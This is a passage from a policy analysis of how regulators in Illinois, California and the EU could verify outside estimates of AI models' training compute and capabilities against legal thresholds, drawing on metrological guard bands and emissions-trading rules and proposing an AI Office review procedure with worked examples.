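Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as unique in requiring independent audits, which California and New York do not require. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't limit how many years a developer may use the same auditor.

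The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The 10^26 threshold is in the definitions section, so the auditor has no duty to check the compute figure that brought the developer under the law. A company that wrongly puts itself below the threshold never hires an auditor who might notice the mistake. The disclosure statement that large developers must file from 2027 wouldn't reveal it either, since the listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts.

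The law covers capabilities in a little more detail. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of its assessments. An auditor can report that the developer skipped a test it had promised, but the law doesn't require the auditor to run that test.

**California.** The second bill Newsom signed, SB 813, covers how outside organisations may assess AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Ramos, the governor's office calls the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for this work, so California's rules may fill part of the gap. As described, neither California bill requires developers to get an outside estimate of compute or capabilities.

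Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, developers are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the developer looked early enough and couldn't find an evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the tests cover capabilities and risks, not training compute.

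Article 92 of the AI Act is closer to the Gujarat model because it takes the choice away from the developer. The AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can also demand access to the model, including through its source code. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects the experts, to an implementing act.

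An Article 92 evaluation could clearly cover capabilities, and probably also compute when a provider's compliance depends on the figure. But the Commission starts the process, so the firm in Lyon can't order an evaluation of its supplier.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these terms commits the companies to produce a compute or capability figure, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

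| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | Compute figure | Capability figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Outside the audit | Audit of the developer's process, not a new test |
| California AB 1405 | Not its subject; it regulates the auditors | No duty to obtain one | No duty to obtain one |
| California SB 813 | Not its subject; it concerns how verifiers assess compliance | Perhaps, where a state law depends on compute | Perhaps, where a state law depends on capability |
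| EU Code of Practice | The developer | No | Yes, for systemic-risk models |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Probably, if compliance depends on it | Yes |
| White House accord | The company, presumably | No commitment | No commitment |

### Access to confidential records

An estimator who can see the developer's records will usually do better than one working from public facts, but developers have secrets to protect. A rival that knew a model's size and mix of training data would know something about how to copy it.

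Each developer currently negotiates evaluators' access separately. Brundage and colleagues write that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish. They want standard terms that give developers a chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

In an on-site review, the estimator reads the records at the developer's premises and leaves them there. Illinois gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets developers require that the review happen on site and restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make later checks harder. If an estimator can't keep notes on how they chose a utilisation figure, a second reviewer can't retrace the choice. A sensible compromise would be to keep a complete file in a sealed archive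 at the developer's site, which the regulator could open. Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but has no similar rule for the auditor's working papers. The developer may also redact the copy it sends to the state.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This suits compute estimates well because they require so little information. Two people could inspect the chip logs and tell their colleagues the number of chip-hours, the number format and the utilisation, without revealing the data or the design of the model. Capability testing needs wider access, since an evaluator searching for hidden abilities may have to train the model further.

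Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise records too sensitive to share. For adding up chip-hours, a short program that both sides have read would be simpler and easier to trust.

The developer asks the cloud company that rented it chips for a signed statement confirming the total. A useful statement would give the type of chip, the hours, the dates and every account it covers, including those of affiliates. It wouldn't need to disclose anything about the model. The estimator should also ask whether the cloud company owns part of the developer.

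Such a statement sets only an upper limit, so it can help a developer show that it stayed under 10^25 FLOP, but it can't help the firm in Lyon, which has to show that its base model took *more* than 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Only the original developer can readily confirm that, and it could do so in one sentence without giving the actual figure. Modifiers would do well to ask for that confirmation before they ask for the figure.

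### Who checks the estimators

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published reviews of how good the audits are.

Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might do so under such a scheme, including Apollo Research, METR and Epoch AI. They know the work first-hand, and some of their employers could gain from a larger market for it. The proposal would also subject those employers to inspection, so it does more than serve their commercial interests.

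The case for the body rests on Gujarat's experience without one. The state had qualifications, certificates, rotation and the power to strike off cheats, but auditors still falsely reported compliance in nearly a third of readings. A registry that only admits people would resemble that failed system, though California's may go further. According to a CalMatters summary written before AB 1405 was signed, the bill lets the agency investigate violations, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General, and it protects employees of audit firms who report wrongdoing. Investigating complaints is useful, but a client that got the figure it wanted is unlikely to complain, so somebody also has to check estimates at random.

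The objection is cost, which falls hardest on small developers because much of it is fixed. If an oversight body costs €5 million a year and the market produces 50 estimates, spreading the cost evenly adds €100,000 to each. That is far too much for a firm that could instead write some documentation and summarise its training data. If the regulator only hires a second estimator to check one in five estimates, at €10,000 per check, the extra cost averages €2,000 per estimate.

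The penalty for failing a check also has to be large enough to deter dishonesty. Suppose an estimator expects to earn €10,000 in repeat business by skewing an estimate to suit a client. If there is a one-in-five chance of a check, and a check always finds the problem, the penalty must exceed €50,000 to outweigh the gain. Losing accreditation would cost a busy estimator that much, but not someone who signs one report a year.

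The regulator should therefore start with random checks and build the larger institution when there is enough work for it to oversee. Large developers could still pay most of that institution's costs. The PCAOB gets most of its income from listed companies in proportion to their market value, and the smallest pay nothing. The SEC's cut to the PCAOB's budget also suggests that a new body would need an income that politicians can't easily reduce after it makes an unpopular decision.

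### Who is liable for a wrong estimate

Under current rules, the developer carries nearly all the risk. In the EU, a developer that adopts an outside estimate remains responsible for it. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the law sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly. Brundage and colleagues expect a single mid-level audit to cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone is a modest deterrent.

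Leaving the risk with the developer gives it a reason to choose its estimator carefully, provided it fears both high and low estimates. The firm in Lyon mainly fears a low one. If its estimator's figure is three times too high, the firm saves money and will consider suing only if the Commission discovers the error and fines it. Ordinary contract law therefore gives the estimator little reason to worry about overestimates, the error that most concerns a regulator.

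Making estimators pay for every wrong figure would be worse. They often work from incomplete evidence, and the sums at stake for a large developer could bankrupt a small research group. Those who stayed in the market would give ranges too wide to be proved wrong.

A fairer rule would punish an estimator for hiding a conflict of interest, leaving out inconvenient evidence or departing from the shared method without saying so. An estimator who followed the method and disclosed the uncertainty would not be punished, even if the figure was wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose similar legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that they follow established practice and that victims can still hold someone responsible.

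A single miss is weak evidence that an estimator was careless. The true value should fall outside about one in ten of an estimator's 90% ranges, or two in 20 independent estimates on average. Eight or more misses in 20 would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 times, so they would give a regulator good grounds to suspend the estimator without proving what went wrong in any one case.

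## Deciding whether to accept the estimate

The European Commission doesn't approve compute estimates in advance. A developer that concludes its model is below a threshold files nothing, keeps its calculation and shows it if the AI Office asks. Only a developer that notifies the Commission and contests its classification gets a formal decision. For everyone else, the AI Office accepts an estimate by reading it and taking no further action.

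### Five possible responses

| Response | What happens to the outside figure | Who pays if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it and demand records | The regulator ignores it | The developer, which has to find the records |
| Apply a conservative default | A fixed number replaces it | The developer, which may take on duties it doesn't owe |
| Make an official estimate | The regulator uses it as a comparison, if at all | The regulator, which has to defend its own number |
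| Accept it as rebuttable evidence | It stands until someone produces better evidence | The developer, once that evidence appears |
| Treat it as a safe harbour | It stands even if it is wrong | The public |

Demanding records makes sense when somebody has them. For a base model, that means asking the company that trained it.

A default is easy to apply and predictable, and EU law already uses one for modifiers that can't know or estimate the original model's compute. But it is crude because it ignores whatever the developer does know.

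An official estimate would be free of client pressure. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator use a different method from the developer's. That takes skilled staff, so it suits a few large models near a threshold.

A safe harbour gives a developer the most protection. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard. Companies that follow one receive a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission notes a code of practice does not give. But a harmonised standard would cover how a developer carries out its duties, while a compute estimate helps determine whether the developer has those duties.

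The present EU rules come closest to treating an estimate as rebuttable evidence, because a model's class depends on the compute it actually used, not on the developer's estimate. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is under 10^25 FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, and the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. A careful estimate made in good faith should count in the developer's favour when the Commission considers a fine, but it doesn't cancel the duties.

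### The case for accepting outside figures

The argument for accepting outside estimates has four premises: some figures can't be recovered, using the same method for every firm treats them alike, small developers lack the expertise to produce the figures, and regulators lack the staff to do it for them. If all four are true, refusing outside estimates would punish firms for lacking figures they can't produce.

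Microsoft has argued for the first two. Its position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, points out that a modifier may have no way of knowing the original model's compute. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent its position to the economics ministry in June 2025.

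The first premise is true of the firm in Lyon but not of a developer that threw its logs away, so a regulator that accepts outside estimates has to tell the two apart.

On the second premise, Microsoft's position paper says there is no standard method for measuring training compute, which makes figures hard to compare. Microsoft wanted the Commission to support international work on a standard and, until one exists, to let companies rely on robust estimates if they explain how they made them. The guidelines published the following month allow roughly that. Microsoft wasn't neutral, because it also wanted the 10^25 threshold raised tenfold.

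A common method makes estimates comparable across firms, but it can also put the same wrong assumption into every estimate. Suppose every estimator assumes 30% utilisation. A developer that used 1.5×10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation would be estimated at 9×10^24, under the threshold, while a rival that used the same total at 30% would be estimated over it. Treating firms alike therefore requires using a firm's own measurements wherever they exist, and standard assumptions only for the rest.

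The third premise is weaker for compute than for capabilities. The European Commission chose compute as a criterion partly because it is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", and it wanted something simple for the many firms that have to check their status. A small developer that knows its chip-hours can calculate its compute in perhaps an afternoon. A developer that can't produce a figure usually lacks evidence rather than expertise, and an outsider may lack the same evidence. Few small firms, however, could test capabilities themselves, which requires running the reference models, finding the faults in a test setup and calculating a defensible range.

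Erben and colleagues accept the fourth premise. They cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and warn that each assessment could need substantial expertise. With outside estimates, the AI Office would not have to produce the figures itself, but its staff would still have to judge them. This saves work only if every file has the same layout, so that an official can find a doubtful assumption in an hour.

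The premises support accepting outside figures as evidence when the records are unavailable, but not protecting a figure that turns out to be wrong. A safe harbour needs the further premise that firms can't plan if their legal status may change years later. That worry is fair, but protecting firms from fines for the period before anyone knew of the error would address most of it. They could then plan for the cost of future compliance, which they would have owed anyway.

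### The case against

One objection to accepting an outside estimate is that it shifts responsibility from the developer to someone who doesn't sell the model. If the figure is wrong, the developer can blame the estimator, who can blame the missing data. The Commission's rules already leave the developer responsible, and a regulator should keep it that way by making the developer sign the filing and state which inputs it checked. Even a small firm can check whether the technical paper its estimator cites contains the token count used in the estimate.

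A second objection is that firms will shop for a favourable estimator, and the evidence from Gujarat and from credit ratings supports it. If every estimate had to be registered and filed, the AI Office could enforce that rule by giving no weight to filings that break it.

Outside figures can also look more exact than they are. Erben and colleagues stress that neither of the main formulas gives the true amount of compute, because chip drivers, software optimisation and hardware instructions all affect the final count. A report that gives a single figure, such as 8.0×10^24 FLOP, hides this uncertainty. The regulator can require a range and base its decision on that.

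The hardest objection to answer is that accepting an outside estimate can reward a developer for lacking records. Suppose a developer used 1.3×10^25 FLOP at 55% utilisation and then deleted its logs. An outsider who knows the chip-hours but not the utilisation might reasonably assume 35% and estimate 8.3×10^24 FLOP. The developer would then escape the presumption of high-impact capabilities because the records are gone. Adverse inferences, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, are effective against a developer that hides records but would be harsh on one that could never have had them. A rule that counts uncertainty against the developer, whatever its cause, avoids having to prove motive in every case.

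### Guard bands

Laboratories have the same problem whenever they compare a measurement with a legal limit. The general guide is JCGM (2012), from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called the guard band.

Without a guard band, a regulator accepts any estimate below the threshold. JCGM calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk. If an estimate is just below the threshold, there is nearly a 50% chance that the true value is above it. With a guard band, the regulator accepts only estimates far enough below the threshold that the true value is probably below it too.

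If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the true value exceeds the threshold is

P(over) = 1 − Φ((T − y) / u)

T is the threshold, y is the estimate and u is the standard uncertainty, the typical size of the error. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose an estimate is 8×10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25, and the true value has a 95% chance of being within 30% of the estimate. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard uncertainties on each side of the estimate, so the standard uncertainty u is 0.3 × 8×10^24 / 1.96, or about 1.2×10^24. The threshold is 1.63 standard uncertainties above the estimate, and the chance that the true value exceeds it is about 5%.

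Now suppose the 95% interval is a factor of 2 either way. Because this error is a factor, the bell curve belongs on a logarithmic scale. The standard uncertainty is ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, and the distance to the threshold is ln(10/8), or 0.223. The threshold is therefore only 0.63 standard uncertainties away, and the chance that the model is over it is about 26%. To be 95% confident that the model is under the threshold, the regulator would need an estimate below about 5.6×10^24.

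A margin's confidence level matters as much as its width, and the Commission's 30% margin doesn't have one. If a developer means that its estimate will be within 30% about two times in three, the chance of being over the threshold in the first example rises from 5% to 20%. A reviewer can't calculate either number from a filing that gives only "±30%".

The shape of the distribution can also decide a case. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for chemical laboratories, introduced the logarithmic version for some lopsided uncertainties. In a Eurachem example reposted by LabRulez, a laboratory measured 3.3 nanograms per gram in a sample. The sample passed because the acceptance limit was 3.6 on the logarithmic assumption, but it would have failed on the ordinary bell curve, which gives a limit of 3.2. For compute, the choice hardly matters at ±30%,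 where both versions give about 5%, but it matters a lot for wider ranges. A shared methodology should specify the distribution in advance.

**Effect of keeping records.** Guard bands answer much of the objection about ignorance, because a developer with poorer records has to meet a lower limit. If a developer's logs support a 95% range of ±10%, its estimate can be as high as 9.2×10^24 FLOP and still pass at 95% confidence. Without the logs, and with a range of a factor of 2, the limit is 5.6×10^24. The difference is 3.6×10^24 FLOP, or about two million chip-hours at the rate in the Commission's H100 example. A developer that wants to train a model between those two limits without entering the top class therefore has a strong reason to keep its records. The rule doesn't stop an estimator from stating a range that is too narrow, so the range needs as much checking as the central figure.

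### Punishing needs a different margin

Some authorities have the opposite concern from a cautious regulator and want clear evidence before they act against someone. JCGM calls the rule for these cases guarded rejection. In its example, police use a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

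To be 95% sure that a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP before fining its developer for failing to notify, the Commission would need an estimate of about 1.8×10^25 if the estimate has a factor-of-2 range. An estimate between 5.6×10^24 and 1.8×10^25 would be too uncertain either to clear the developer or to fine it. With a ±30% range, the estimates that are too uncertain are those between 8.0×10^24 and 1.3×10^25.

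Eurachem's guide allows for such results with decision rules that include conditional or inconclusive outcomes. In the middle zone, the AI Office should ask for better evidence and set a deadline. If none arrives, it could encourage the developer to notify and contest the classification at the same time, which the law allows. The guidelines give some support for this caution, since a developer may have to notify during planning once it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, a lower bar than near-certainty. But the presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can use a guard band to decide whom to question, but falling within the band isn't enough to put a model in the class.

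### How costs move the cut-off

JCGM points out that reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. The cut-off therefore depends on how bad each mistake is, and mathematics alone can't show that 5% is the right chance to tolerate.

Let M be the loss from missing a model that is over the threshold, and F the loss from wrongly including one that is under it. If p is the chance that the model is over, clearing it has an expected loss of p × M, and including it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. Clearing it is better when p is less than F / (F + M).

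| Harm of a miss compared with a wrong inclusion | Tolerable chance of being over | Highest acceptable estimate at ±30% | Highest acceptable estimate at a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 4 times | 20% | 8.9×10^24 | 7.4×10^24 |
| 9 times | 10% | 8.4×10^24 | 6.4×10^24 |
| 19 times | 5% | 8.0×10^24 | 5.6×10^24 |
| 99 times | 1% | 7.4×10^24 | 4.4×10^24 |

A 95% rule therefore assumes that missing a model is 19 times as bad as wrongly including one. That ratio is hard to defend for the one-third rule when the original model is small, because a miss means that a modifier didn't document its changes. It is easier to defend for a model that might have dangerous capabilities, though a model slightly over 10^25 FLOP is probably well behind the leading models by now, and missing it may do little harm.

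The size of a possible mistake also matters, and a wider range makes mistakes both more likely and potentially larger. If an estimate of 8×10^24 is accurate to within ±30%, the true figure is almost certainly below 1.5×10^25, so any mistake will be small. If the range is a factor of 2, there is about a 4% chance that training the model took more than 1.5×10^25.

Developers' choice of compute budget also affects how often the Commission is likely to misjudge whether a model is over the threshold. JCGM observes that inspectors have fewer chances to be wrong when a factory's products are rarely close to a limit. If developers choose their budgets to finish just under 10^25 FLOP, the models that the Commission reviews will cluster near the threshold, where errors are most likely.

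### How emissions trading handles missing measurements

The EU's Emissions Trading System has faced similar problems since 2005. Power stations and factories must report their greenhouse gas emissions each year and surrender one allowance per tonne. Most of them calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, so the system depends on estimates. An accredited outsider has to verify every annual report.

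The EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation sets uncertainty limits in tiers, at 95% confidence. For the amount of fuel burned, the lowest tier allows ±7.5% and the highest ±1.5%. Large plants generally have to meet the highest tiers, while small plants may use lower tiers. A plant can drop to a lower tier if the required one is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive.

If a plant can't meet even the lowest tier for part of its emissions, it may use a fall-back method of its own design. But it must show every year that the uncertainty for the whole plant is no more than 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%. The 2.5% limit applies to plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes.

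| Situation | Emissions trading | EU compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reporting | ±1.5% to ±7.5% for the amount of fuel | ±30%, in the developer's best judgement |
| The usual method is impossible | Another method, within ±2.5% to ±7.5% for the whole plant | A fixed fallback for modifiers only |
| Part of the data is missing | The plant fills the gap with a conservative estimate | No specific rule |
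| No acceptable report arrives | The authority makes a conservative estimate | The Commission can designate the model if it concludes that it belongs in the top class |

The last row is the most useful because it shows how a regulator can keep plants from gaining by not reporting. When a plant files no verified report, or files one that breaks the rules, the national authority estimates the emissions itself and deliberately errs on the high side. A plant that doesn't surrender enough allowances pays €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances.

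The AI Office could make a conservative estimate from cloud bills in the same way, by assuming that every rented chip-hour went into the model and that utilisation was 60%, the top of the usual range. If a developer had rented 3 million H100 hours and lost its logs, the estimate would be 6.4×10^24 FLOP, safely under 10^25, so the AI Office wouldn't need the logs. With 5 million hours, the estimate would be 1.07×10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to find evidence of lower utilisation or other uses for the chips, or accept the duties.

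Compute figures can have looser tolerances than emissions figures, mainly because an error in compute usually doesn't change which rules apply. A plant pays for each tonne it emits, so if it emits a million tonnes and under-reports by 2.5%, it avoids buying 25,000 allowances, worth €1.75 million at €70 each. Developers aren't charged per operation, and if a model took 4×10^25 FLOP to train, a 30% error would leave it in the same regulatory class.

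Demanding 2% accuracy for training compute would also be odd, because it is a proxy whose relationship to capability changes severalfold in a year. Fuel is measured with calibrated meters and weighbridges, but nobody calibrates utilisation.

The tolerance for error in a compute estimate should therefore depend on how far the estimate is from the threshold, whereas emissions trading bases the tolerance on the size of the plant. With a threshold of 10^25, an estimate of 2×10^24 can be too low by a factor of almost 5 without the true figure reaching the threshold. At 5×10^24, the tolerable error is a factor of almost 2. At 9.5×10^24, it is about 5%, so a developer that close to the threshold needs records almost as good as a power station's.

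### What EU enforcement shows so far

The Commission's enforcement powers are only about two months old, so practice on outside estimates is not yet settled. The AI Office's first requests for information suggest that it expects companies to have classified their models already, as Mätzler concluded. If so, a firm that relies on an outside estimate should have it on file before a request arrives, because an estimate commissioned afterwards will look like a defence.

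The European Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". It encourages developers to talk to the AI Office informally during training, and expects those with systemic-risk models to report proactively. For companies that follow the code of practice, the Commission intends to focus enforcement on whether they keep to it, and may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. Other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

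This favours a developer that shows the office an uncertain estimate early, but does little about one that never files. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The EU would need help from governments outside Europe for this, as it would for other checks on cloud companies.

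### A procedure for the AI Office

The procedure below is a proposal, though parts of it follow existing guidance. It starts with what the developer puts in the file:

1. The threshold at issue, the counting rules used, and whether a high or a low figure would help the developer.
2. The estimate, its 95% range and the shape of the distribution, with a separate figure for each component.
3. The source of every input, marked as measured, published, supplied by the developer or assumed.
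4. For each training phase, the type and number of chips, the running time, the number format and the utilisation, or else the parameters and tokens.
5. An explanation of each missing record and the steps the developer took to get it, including any refusal from the original developer.
6. Every estimate the developer commissioned, with the date it registered each one.
7. A statement, signed by the developer, that it has checked the inputs it was able to check.

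Item 4 can consist of averages. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips something fails about every half hour, so logs for individual chips would give the reviewer too much to read. If the model hasn't been trained yet, they would also ask for the shortest and longest planned training times and the results of the developer's small trial runs. They add that the paperwork should be proportionate to the need for verification. A developer at 10^24 FLOP should need only one cloud bill to show that it is under 10^25.

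When two estimates conflict, the reviewer first checks that both estimators counted the same work, then compares the gap between the figures with their stated ranges. Suppose one estimate is 6×10^24 and the other is 1.4×10^25, and each claims to be within 30% at 95% confidence. If both claims were right and the errors were independent, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand, so at least one of the ranges is almost certainly wrong.

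Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake, because their geometric mean, about 9.2×10^24, is under the threshold and hides the disagreement. The reviewer should find the input on which the estimators differ and ask which of them has better evidence for it. If nobody can settle that, the less favourable figure should stand until the developer provides better evidence. That is the higher figure for a developer's own model and usually the lower one for a modifier's base model.

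**Reopening a decision.** The office should reopen a case only if new information could change the result. If someone revises an estimate from 3×10^24 to 2.5×10^24 and both figures are clearly acceptable, the office can note the change without reopening the case. Good reasons to reopen include a disclosure by the original developer, an undeclared training run, proof that an input was false, and further training that brings the model closer to the threshold. If the counting rules change, the developer has done nothing wrong, so it should get time to comply and face no penalty for the past.

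When an honest estimate proves wrong, the developer should take on the duties from then on and pay no fine for the earlier period. This is more lenient than the current guidelines, which date the duties back to the moment the model met the condition. Back-dating makes sense for a developer that hid something, but it creates unavoidable breaches for one that disclosed its uncertainty.

The penalty for a missing record should depend on why it is missing. A modifier that never had access to the original developer's logs should pay nothing, and the width of its estimated range will already count against it. A developer that failed to keep its own logs should face the conservative estimate and a modest fixed fine, whether or not its model is over the threshold. If the fine applied only to models over the threshold, a developer could still gain by not keeping the logs needed to tell whether its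 model was over.

Refusal deserves the heaviest penalty. Article 101 of the AI Act already lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring a formal request or giving misleading answers, up to the same maximum as for other breaches. But the Act doesn't clearly require developers that believe they are under a threshold to keep compute logs. The Commission could advise anyone who uses more than a tenth of 10^25 FLOP to keep them. That is about 570,000 H100 hours, so the advice would burden very few firms.

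### The procedure applied to the firm in Lyon

The firm used 4×10^23 FLOP to modify its base model, so it has no provider's duties if training the original took more than 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Suppose its estimator learns from the model's files that it has 30 billion parameters, and from the original developer's technical paper that it was trained on 16 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.9×10^24 FLOP, and the estimator states a 95% range of a factor of 1.5 either way.

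The firm needs the true figure to be high, so the guard band is above the critical value. At 95% confidence, the estimate has to exceed about 1.7×10^24, and it does. The firm's figure for its own fine-tuning compute is also uncertain. If fine-tuning took 20% more compute than that figure, the original model's compute would have to exceed 1.44×10^24 and the estimate would have to exceed 2.0×10^24, which it still does.

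Now suppose the AI Office estimates training compute from benchmark scores and gets 9×10^23 FLOP, which is under the critical value, with a 95% range of a factor of 5. This estimate is so imprecise that its gap from the firm's estimate is unsurprising. Combining the two, weighted by precision, gives about 2.7×10^24 FLOP. The office should accept the firm's estimate after checking that the 16 trillion tokens are the number used in training and not the size of a larger collection.

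The result changes if the paper gives no token count. Suppose the estimator gets about the same answer, 3×10^24, from benchmark scores alone, with a range of a factor of 5. To be accepted at 95% confidence, the estimate would have to exceed 4.6×10^24, so the office would reject it and apply the fallback. There is about a 13% chance that the original took less than 1.2×10^24. Since the only consequence of a mistake would be some documentation, the office might reasonably tolerate a 20% chance of one for this kind of case, and then the firm would pass. The office should choose the percentage for the whole class of cases before it sees this one.

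### The procedure applied to a contested classification

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP and argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer's evaluator reports a score of 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% range of ±3 points. The leading model scores 167. This example assumes that the Commission treats models scoring 155 or above as matching the most advanced, although in reality it has set no such number.

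With a range of ±3, the score has to be below about 152.5 for 95% confidence that the model is under the cut-off. The first result is well below that. But the range covers only chance variation in the questions and answers, not the possibility that the evaluator failed to draw out the model's best performance, which is the usual weakness of a negative result.

The AI Office therefore asks for a second run in the software the developer sells to customers, and the score rises to 153. The chance that the model belongs at 155 or above is now about 10%, twice what the office tolerates. The office should base its decision on the higher score and reject the argument, unless the developer can show a flaw in the second run. It should also ask why the model scored five points lower in the first setup. Erben and colleagues mention a helpful check for forecasts, in which a developer predicts its model's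 test results in advance and the regulator sees how well the developer understood the model.

A good combined score wouldn't be enough to decide either. The model could have scored the same 148 overall and still matched the leaders at software engineering. To judge whether a modified model is no more capable than its original, Microsoft's position paper proposed comparing the two across a majority of relevant benchmark categories instead of on every benchmark. A majority rule protects developers from one noisy test. Applied here, it would also clear a model whose single strong area might be the one that creates the risk. The office should therefore look at each area separately and repeat any test with a surprising result.

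The developer remains in the top class, and its duties have applied throughout. It may soon fall behind the leaders, whose scores keep rising. But the guidelines describe a reassessment after six months only for models that the Commission itself designated. A developer that notified on time and had its argument rejected has no equally clear way to request a reassessment.
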